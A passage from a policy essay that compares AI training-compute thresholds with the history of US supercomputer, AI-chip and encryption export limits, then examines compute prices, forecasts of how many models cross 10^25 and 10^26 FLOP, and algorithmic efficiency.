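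Computer makers pressed hardest for higher limits. Industry leaders had praised the 1993 increase, and CCIA (1999), a trade association for computer and communications companies, welcomed the 1999 increase on the day it was announced. The Commerce Department largely agreed with them. Congress mostly resisted them, and it passed the 1997 law because it worried that weapons programmes were acquiring American machines. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not speak for the main panel, called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed indexing them to computer performance to take the argument out of politics. The government continued to set each threshold by hand for the next decade.

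### A new formula in 2006

After 2002 the government stopped adjusting the MTOPS limit and changed the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced composite theoretical performance with *adjusted peak performance*, measured in weighted teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type). The change carried out a December 2005 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

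In 2006, GAO summarised the President's reasons for the new formula, which were that it followed industry standards, was easier to calculate, and separated special-order supercomputers from commercial systems more accurately. The formula gave extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which specialised supercomputers used more than ordinary ones did, so two machines with the same raw speed could score differently. A better measure can widen the gap in scores between the machines a government wants to control and those already widely owned, while raising the threshold leaves that gap unchanged.

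The revisions continued. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the President's report on it didn't reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. That fourteen-month delay was nearly as long as the doubling time of the old MTOPS limit.

### AI chips since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits on AI chips that the bureau had introduced on 7 October 2022. The original limits covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a year, Nvidia had designed two chips for Chinese customers to stay under the connection limit, the A800 and the H800. They did the arithmetic for AI about as fast as Nvidia's A100 and H100 but had slower connections.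 DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance, or TPP, together with a new measure, *performance density*. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that is

312 × 16 = 4,992

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the limits as a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip's performance density is at least 5.92. The A100 is just over the 4,800 limit, and so is the A800, because its slower connections do not change its TPP.

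The bureau added the density condition because a buyer who can't have one large chip might link several small ones of the same quality. The condition sets a lower performance threshold for small chips that are powerful for their size. Nvidia continued to redesign its products to escape the limits, producing the slower H20 and a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090. The original RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had exceeded the 4,800 limit, much as the Power Mac had exceeded an earlier export limit in 1999.

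The US government had only ever raised its supercomputer limits, but in 2025 it tightened and then loosened its AI chip policy within months. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and again sorted countries into tiers. In *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had not formally consulted the industry and disputed the government's claim that most AI technology would be unaffected. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had begun requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant them, although neither the chip nor the 4,800 limit had changed in those three months.

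The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 exports, sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for case-by-case review. That is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The licence requirement remains at 4,800 TPP, so the new ceiling is not comparable to the increases in the MTOPS table. The rule changed how officials treat an application. Unlike the supercomputer limits, it also caps quantity. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to check the chips' performance before export.

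How strict the policy is therefore depends a good deal on the people who review applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The limit in practice can change a lot from one year to the next even if the number in the *Federal Register* stays the same.

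A January 2025 rule set some limits years in advance. The rule covers the checks that chip factories make on their customers, and it uses transistor counts to decide when a chip is no longer presumed to be an advanced AI chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the limit as 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, a rise of 14% in two years. The old MTOPS limit rose by that much every three months on average, though transistor counts and operations per second need not grow together.

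### Limits on rented computing

The bureau's restrictions on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with a significant amount of computing, defined as more than 12 million TPP in total across all the chips involved. Data centres that operate as a single system count together. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network.

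The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to others. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

The bureau now looks at what GAO calls the cluster, counting all the chips together. This improves on rating them one by one because a customer can no longer get round the limit by renting more chips of a permitted type. But the new limit is still a limit on speed, which restricts what the history of export controls can show about how long a training threshold will last. The MTOPS limit doubled about every 15 months because the machines on sale became faster. The life of a training threshold also depends on better algorithms,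 which the supercomputer record doesn't measure.

The gap between speed and total is easy to calculate for the new rule. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about 760 H200s. Suppose a company uses that much for a year and achieves 40% of the peak:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

It would pass Scher and colleagues' proposed cap of 10^24 in less than six weeks and be just short of the European threshold by the end of the year.

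## Export limits on encryption strength

The American government also limited exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It set the limit in bits of key length, which amounts to a threshold in compute. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values. If the cipher has no shortcuts, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which takes on average

2^k / 2 = 2^(k−1)

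attempts. For a 40-bit key that is about 5.5 × 10^11. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16 times as many attempts, or about 65,000 times.

The encryption limits were meant to keep the encryption on foreign messages weak enough for American agencies to break, whereas the supercomputer limits were meant to keep computing power away from foreign buyers. As computing got cheaper, other people could break the weak encryption too.

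### From 40 bits to almost no limit

At the start of 1996, companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used 40-bit keys and one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) describes this policy and its exceptions. US officials decided case by case whether to allow exports of anything stronger, and had approved some financial uses of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES was a 56-bit cipher that IBM and the National Security Agency developed in the 1970s and that the government used for its own unclassified data.

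Encryption still counted as a munition until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved it to the Commerce Department's list that December. According to the abstract reproduced by AI Analytics, the rule let companies export 56-bit products, but only if they committed to developing "recoverable" encryption, which gives the authorities a way to obtain the key.

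The Bureau of Export Administration issued two more rules in 1998, both called *Encryption Items*. The September rule let banks and financial institutions in many countries buy products of any key length, and the December rule dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. Also in December, according to USIA (2000), a US government news service, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to release mass-market products of up to 64 bits and other encryption of up to 56 bits from export controls.

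The United States implemented the Wassenaar agreement in January 2000 and went much further. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to non-government buyers, and retail products to governments as well, everywhere except a few countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism. Products still had to pass a technical review. In October the bureau removed the 30-day waiting period and the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

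### What it cost to break a key

In 1995, two French graduate students broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser. It took them a few days and cost them nothing because they used idle time on their school's computers, according to Blaze and colleagues. In January 1997, the company RSA offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

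Blaze and colleagues estimated what other attackers could do with the technology of late 1995. The times are averages for finding one key:

| Attacker's budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
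| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

For a while, people outside government broke 56-bit keys only by pooling volunteers' computers. These efforts involved up to 22,000 volunteers with more than 50,000 processors, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly, and the fastest took 39 days. Then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine for the purpose in less than a year and for less than $250,000. EFF announced that the machine found a 56-bit DES key in July 1998 after 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second.

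EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, since an average search at that rate would have taken nearly five days. The machine had tested about 1.8 × 10^16 keys, a quarter of the total. Most of the budget went on one-time research and design, according to the *DES Key Search Project* page, so a second machine would have cost much less. Six months later the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers found another key in nearly 23 hours, testing 240 billion keys a second (EFF, 1999).

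The machine was almost 40 times slower than the table's estimate for $300,000 of custom chips. The estimate was evidently too optimistic about how fast a small group's first attempt would be, but it was correct that a modest organisation could break DES.

### How many bits a key needs

Blaze and colleagues also calculated how long a key should be to resist an opponent who could spend between $10 million and $300 million. An opponent with $10 million would need about six years to break a 75-bit key, and one with $300 million would need about 70 days, at a cost of $19 million per key. They considered 75 bits sufficient for 1996.

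Many secrets have to last longer, so they added a margin for cheaper computing. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which gives an attacker one more bit every 18 months. Over twenty years that comes to

20 / 1.5 ≈ 13.3 bits

They rounded this up to 14 and recommended keys of at least 90 bits. The same calculation gives the life of a margin under a training threshold. A margin of b bits is a factor of R = 2^b, and it lasts 1.5 × b years.

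Safety margins are much easier to add in cryptography than in compute thresholds. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, so a designer can add decades of protection with little extra computing, whereas leaving a large margin when setting a training threshold means regulating more models.

One of their forecasts was nearly right. They expected that in ten years an attacker with $10,000 would find a DES key in less than a week. In 2006, German researchers built a machine called COPACABANA for about that price, and it found a key in roughly nine days on average.

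The calculation assumes that nobody finds a shortcut through the cipher. Blaze and colleagues admit that most cryptographers would call this assumption rash. Many would make keys at least twice as long to guard against a shortcut. The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted to sell products with stronger encryption abroad, paid for the meeting that led to the paper. This funding is a reason to check the paper's numbers, and EFF's machine was a fairly good check.

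### Why the limits collapsed

Cheaper computing explains why 40-bit keys stopped protecting anyone, but not why the government abandoned a limit. Between 1992, when the 40-bit rule was set, and the end of 1998, attackers gained about four bits at the pace Blaze and colleagues assumed, while the government raised the limit by 16. The 27-fold rise in the supercomputer limit between 1996 and 2002 equals less than five bits of key length.

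In theory, the government could have raised the limit over time. At late-1995 prices, an agency with $300 million would have needed about 51 minutes to find a 64-bit key, and a company with $300,000 would have needed about a month. If the key length each could break in a given time grew by one bit every 18 months, raising the limit at the same pace would have preserved the gap between them. However, this would have worked only if foreign customers were willing to buy encryption that the American government could break.

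The law firm Reed Smith (2000) summarised the software industry's complaint that the rules made American companies uncompetitive by restricting even fairly weak encryption that foreign suppliers readily offered. Cipher designs were public, so a programmer anywhere could turn one into a product without importing anything. The Wassenaar members coordinated their limits partly to deal with foreign competition, but they exempted software in the public domain.

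Demand for encryption was also growing with electronic commerce. Businesses would not send payments or contracts over the internet without it. Strong encryption cost no more to run, so they had no reason to accept a weaker version.

The export limits were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government for the right to publish encryption software, in a case sponsored by EFF. The export rules covered source code on a disk or website but not the same code in a printed book. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the restrictions on source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but before the rehearing the government issued the January 2000 rule, which let people post source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein's case therefore produced no binding appellate decision,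 although another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that source code is protected speech.

The order of events does not show which cause mattered most. The government announced the release of 56-bit products for export two months after EFF broke DES, and the broader liberalisation four months after Bernstein's victory, but companies had been lobbying for both changes throughout. Foreign supply and commercial demand probably mattered most, since they would have undermined any limit low enough for the agencies to break the encryption it allowed. The code-breaking made it much harder to tell customers that the permitted products were safe.

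### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

Software companies had built "export" modes into their products, and many left them there after 2000. In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, an attack on the connection between a browser and a website. An attacker between the two could trick them into using an old export mode with a 512-bit RSA key, then break that key with about $100 of rented computing. Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Initially, 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to it.

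The export limit caused this harm by making companies weaken their security products, and the harm reached American users whom the rules had never covered. A training compute threshold does not require companies to weaken their products, so the lesson applies less to AI laws than to proposals for deliberately weakened hardware or software.

### Schedules that plan for decay

Cryptographers also publish key-length recommendations with dates on them. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, assumed that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982, and calculated how long a key would have to be in a later year to give the same protection. They let computing power per dollar double every 18 months and attackers' budgets double every ten years. The key length for year y is then

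k(y) = 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

which adds about 0.77 bits a year. It gives 70 bits for 2000, 82 for 2016 and 90 for 2026. Blaze and colleagues had wanted 90 bits for secrets that had to last until 2016, mainly because they began with richer attackers. The choice of opponent thus made a difference of eight bits, or about ten years on this schedule.

The website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* compares official recommendations, including those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST stopped accepting 80-bit security, roughly the strength of a 1,024-bit RSA key, for newly protected data after 2013. It accepts 112 bits, roughly a 2,048-bit RSA key, until the end of 2030 and requires at least 128 after that. In a separate plan to replace RSA in anticipation of quantum computers, NIST would discourage 2,048-bit keys from 2030 and disallow them from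 2035.

Companies can therefore plan replacements years before a key becomes dangerous. The fixed numbers in AI laws carry no such expiry dates.

### The records of 2026

It is harder to predict when an RSA key of a given length will become breakable, because RSA has known shortcuts. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. The best published method for large keys, the number field sieve, is far faster than trying every possible factor, so an RSA key must be much longer than a DES-style key to give the same security. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit DES-style key.

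Researchers measure progress by factoring numbers from an old RSA contest. Nadia Heninger, who worked on the 829-bit record of 2020, said regular records are needed to update key-size recommendations (UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*). That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260.

kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, over about two weeks. Lu used the number field sieve and an existing open-source program. Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped adapt the program to graphics processors and tune it. Lu estimates that this made sieving, the most expensive stage, about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work.

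Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that it ran on idle GPUs.

At one doubling every 18 months, a tenfold saving equals five years of hardware progress. Part of the saving came from moving the work to better-suited chips rather than from better software. But it shows how quickly the cost of a computation can fall without any new mathematics, and a schedule based only on chip prices would not have accounted for it.

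Forecasts have also erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. When researchers factored a 768-bit number in December 2009, it seemed reasonable to expect an academic team to factor a 1,024-bit one within a decade, but nobody had publicly done so by December 2026.

There are now other ways to attack keys of that length. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (September 2026) described a practical way to forge signatures against 1,024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had made such forgeries cheaper and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Organisations that followed NIST's schedule had stopped using these keys for new protection more than a decade earlier.

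The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. Closing that gap would take 35 doublings of computing power, or about 52 years at one doubling every 18 months, if nobody finds a better factoring method. Nobody can predict when someone might find one. Cryptographers have set up a 21-member panel, CIRG, to assess claimed breaks. It has published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main replacements for RSA.

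### How far the comparison with AI goes

Encryption is a good comparison for the parts of AI that people can copy. A better training method can spread in a paper, just as a cipher design can. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would restrict research on such methods, which in the United States would probably face the same free-speech objections as the encryption rules did. Export limits also can't recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them.

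Training a large model is harder to hide than using strong encryption was. In 1996 anyone with a personal computer could run strong encryption, whereas a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs thousands of data-centre chips. Thousands of volunteers could also share the search for an encryption key, because the work splits easily into separate pieces. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and computers scattered across the internet are much less suited to that.

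The 896-bit factoring used thirty GPU-years in ten days, which means about 1,100 GPUs running at once. If they were Nvidia H100s and had spent the same time training a model at 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of Scher and colleagues' proposed cap. One researcher did the factoring on idle machines, so a training run of that size might easily escape notice inside a company that owns many more chips. An outsider would first have to obtain 1,100 of them, and a run at the European threshold would take more than 25 times as much computing.

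Commercial pressure would also depend on how a threshold is used. A filter such as the European one lets a company sell its model once it has met its obligations, so customers have less reason to look elsewhere than they did under the 40-bit limit. A cap forbids a valuable product outright, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to resist it or move their training abroad, though they would have to move chips and power supplies as well as software.

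## The falling price of computing and the number of models above each threshold

The computing power a dollar buys has recently grown almost as fast as the doubling every 1.5 years that Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1996. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years.

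The rate at which computing gets cheaper helps determine when smaller developers can afford a training run at a threshold. The number of models above the threshold depends more on how much developers spend, which has grown much faster than chip prices have fallen.

### How much computing a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimated how many units of 24 AI chips their makers sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and what buyers paid. For each quarter it calculated

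performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units) / Σ (price × units)

where TPP is total processing performance, the speed-times-bits score from the export rules. In constant 2025 dollars, the result rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. A comparison of the first and last quarters gives growth of only 40% a year. The 49% comes from a trend line through all twelve quarters and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The older rate that Pilz and colleagues reported, a doubling about every two years, lies within that interval, so there is no clear sign that progress has sped up.

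Three years is a short period for measuring such an uneven trend. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. The price estimates are also rough. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips during this period, so Epoch AI used what they paid their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Prices cover only the chip or module and exclude the rest of the server.

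The bits in the formula matter because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP for both, so Epoch AI's trend leaves out what developers gain by switching to shorter numbers. The thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 count operations without weighting them by precision, and the 6 × N × D formula gives the same total at any precision. A developer who can train equally well with 8-bit numbers therefore pays about half as much to reach the same threshold. If developers made that switch over four years, it would multiply operations per dollar by about 1.19 each year, raising their annual growth from 49% to 77%.

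Other datasets keep the precision fixed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations to keep old and new chips comparable, although newer chips often support faster, less precise formats. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that chips' 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, with further gains from number formats and circuits made for machine learning. Anyone using such a figure to update a threshold should check which precision it refers to.

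### What a run at the threshold costs

Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an Nvidia H100 at 16 bits, and suppose that training achieves 40% of the peak. In an hour the chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that, or $14 million. Heim and Koessler, using a rental price they called optimistic, estimated half these costs for 2024.

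Rental prices have not fallen steadily. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, companies typically paid $2.70 to $3.40 an hour to rent an H100 on contract in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, and no H100s were available without a contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to newly funded AI companies that needed chips.

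Reports from late 2026 differ on what happened next. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in November. But Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that prices rose in the three months to early December. The hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $5.52 to $6.62 in SemiAnalysis's index and from $6.38 to $8.92 in the index of Ornn, another data provider. Ornn's head of markets saw only a small, one-off dip when the American restrictions on remote access took effect. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also reports that rental prices rose during 2026, while the prices AI companies charge their users fell.

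A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, 10^26 FLOP would take about 31 million chip-hours. The table shows the cost at December 2026 prices and when it would fall to $10 million, a sum that a well-funded start-up could spend on a single run. The dates assume that the cost per operation falls in line with Epoch AI's 49% trend.

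| Chip and hourly price | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Falls to $10 million | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Falls to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s at $2 | $140 million | mid-2033 | $14 million | autumn 2027 |
| B200 at $6.62, 16-bit | $204 million | mid-2034 | $20 million | autumn 2028 |
| B200 at $8.92, 16-bit | $275 million | early 2035 | $28 million | mid-2029 |
| B200 at $6.62, 8-bit | $102 million | autumn 2032 | $10 million | already there |

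For a B200 at $6.62 and 16 bits, Epoch AI's confidence interval puts the date for 10^26 anywhere from late 2032 to autumn 2036.

Rents may well fall more slowly than the purchase price of computing. SemiAnalysis's rental index was $6.62 for the H100 in the second half of 2023 and also $6.62 for the B200 in December 2026. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a dollar spent on renting bought about 30% more computing each year. At that rate, the cost of a 10^26 run would not fall to $10 million until 2038. All of that improvement had happened by January 2026, when the H100 index was $2.82. Renting a B200 that December cost slightly more per operation than renting an H100 had in January.

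Developers who own their chips can pay far less. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is about 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 16 bits per dollar spent on chips. If the chips train models for four years at 40% of their peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses up about $23 million worth of them. The full cost is considerably higher because this leaves out servers, networks, buildings, electricity and idle time. Still, a legislature that wants to exempt developers below a certain budget will arrive at very different thresholds depending on whether it assumes they rent or own their chips.

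### The largest runs grow faster than chips get cheaper

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Together with a 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, that gives

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which roughly matches the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest.

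The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one. It produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, though no developer has disclosed one of that size.

The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole data centre trained one model at 40% of its peak speed, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than five hours, 10^26 in less than two days, and reach 5 × 10^27 in a little over three months.

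Leading companies can also afford runs at either threshold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. A 10^26 run on B200s rented at $6.62 an hour would cost about 2% of that quarter's spending.

The largest training runs probably can't keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies have outpaced it by taking a larger share. Epoch AI points out that once these companies use most of the world's AI computing, their growth will depend on how fast chipmakers can expand production, while companies are already investing close to $1 trillion a year in AI. The largest run would go from matching a fixed threshold to 25 times that threshold in two years at fivefold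 annual growth, or in three and a half years at 2.5-fold growth.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

In an April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing and then divided it among models. They estimated that the total would grow 6.3-fold a year based on past training runs, or 3.4-fold based on a forecast of chip production and use. They gave the second estimate three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

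To divide the training compute among models, they looked at 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in an Epoch AI database. Let m be a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run. The share of all training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is then roughly

A(m) = m^k

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 90% of the compute and the next tenfold range uses 9%. The models in that lower range are also ten times smaller, so there are about as many of them. The number in each range depends on λ, the largest run's share of all training compute. A typical model in the top range is about 0.32 times the size of the largest, so the range contains about

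0.9 / (0.32 × λ) ≈ 2.8 / λ

models. In Kumar and Manning's own worked example, a share of 5% gives 56 models and a share of 50% gives five. The total amount of compute does not appear in the formula. This is why their median for that range stays at about 15 new models a year, even though the runs themselves keep growing.

Each time the frontier moves up by a factor of ten, the number of models released each year above a fixed threshold rises by about 15. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the frontier moves about 0.6 of that distance each year on a logarithmic scale, so each year should bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. The median forecasts for 10^25 fit this well, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

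This table gives Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts for fixed thresholds are cumulative.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
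| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

A threshold meant to single out models near the frontier quickly becomes less precise. Based on the ratio of the medians, about 64% of the new models above 10^25 in 2025 would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, but only 31% in 2028. For 10^26, the share falls from about 88% in 2026 to 44% in 2028.

The median forecast of the number of models above a relative threshold is steadier, but the intervals are wide. In 2028 a regulator might face anywhere between 7 and 35 new models. The actual numbers of models within a factor of ten of the frontier from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

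Kumar and Manning tested their model by running it for those same years, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This is a weaker test because they had also used data from those years to build the model. The results are also sensitive to k. When they assumed that smaller models get a larger share of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median number of models above 10^25 in 2028 rose from 165 to 359.

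Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, starts from the money invested in the largest run. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion. The 2027 forecast is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both rely on the same database, so their agreement is only limited support for either.

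### What the actual counts can confirm

Epoch AI's list of models estimated to have taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train ends in mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 23 such models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, so 33 is about what they would have predicted for mid-2025. Their median forecasts for December 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26, but there is no comparable list for that date to check them against.

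Even the count for mid-2025 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included those eight because of their performance and their developers' resources. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the database's coverage depends on what developers make public.

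When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the 30% error that the European Commission allows developers. Errors that large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the benchmark method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

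Inferring compute from performance also becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because a newer model can get the same score with less compute. Epoch AI therefore did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also did not use it for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer. Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores are not independent evidence that compute predicts capability.

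The counts are more complete near the frontier than below it. Both forecasts use a database that includes only notable models, such as those that set a record, cost over $1 million to train or have more than a million monthly users. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 156 of them counted as notable. At the time, 10^23 FLOP was less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs. By the end of 2028, 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would be about as small a fraction, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast includes three models above 10^28 FLOP. If the database then leaves out a similar share of models, the true number above the European threshold would be more than twice their median of 165.

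That number would still differ from the number of models the EU has to supervise. Kumar and Manning note that the EU does not regulate models that developers offer only in other places, such as China, and that it may not count video generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify someone else's model may also have obligations, and neither forecast includes modified models.

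## How much less compute a given ability needs each year

Chip prices and budgets determine who can afford a training run at a compute threshold, but the resulting model's capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. The formula for how long a margin lasts represents improvement in this efficiency as g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Published values of g range from less than 2 to 60, partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

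Many of them report a halving time instead. If the compute needed for some ability halves every h months, then

g = 2^(12/h)

so halving once a year means that g is 2, and halving every six months means that it is 4.

### Early estimates from images and text

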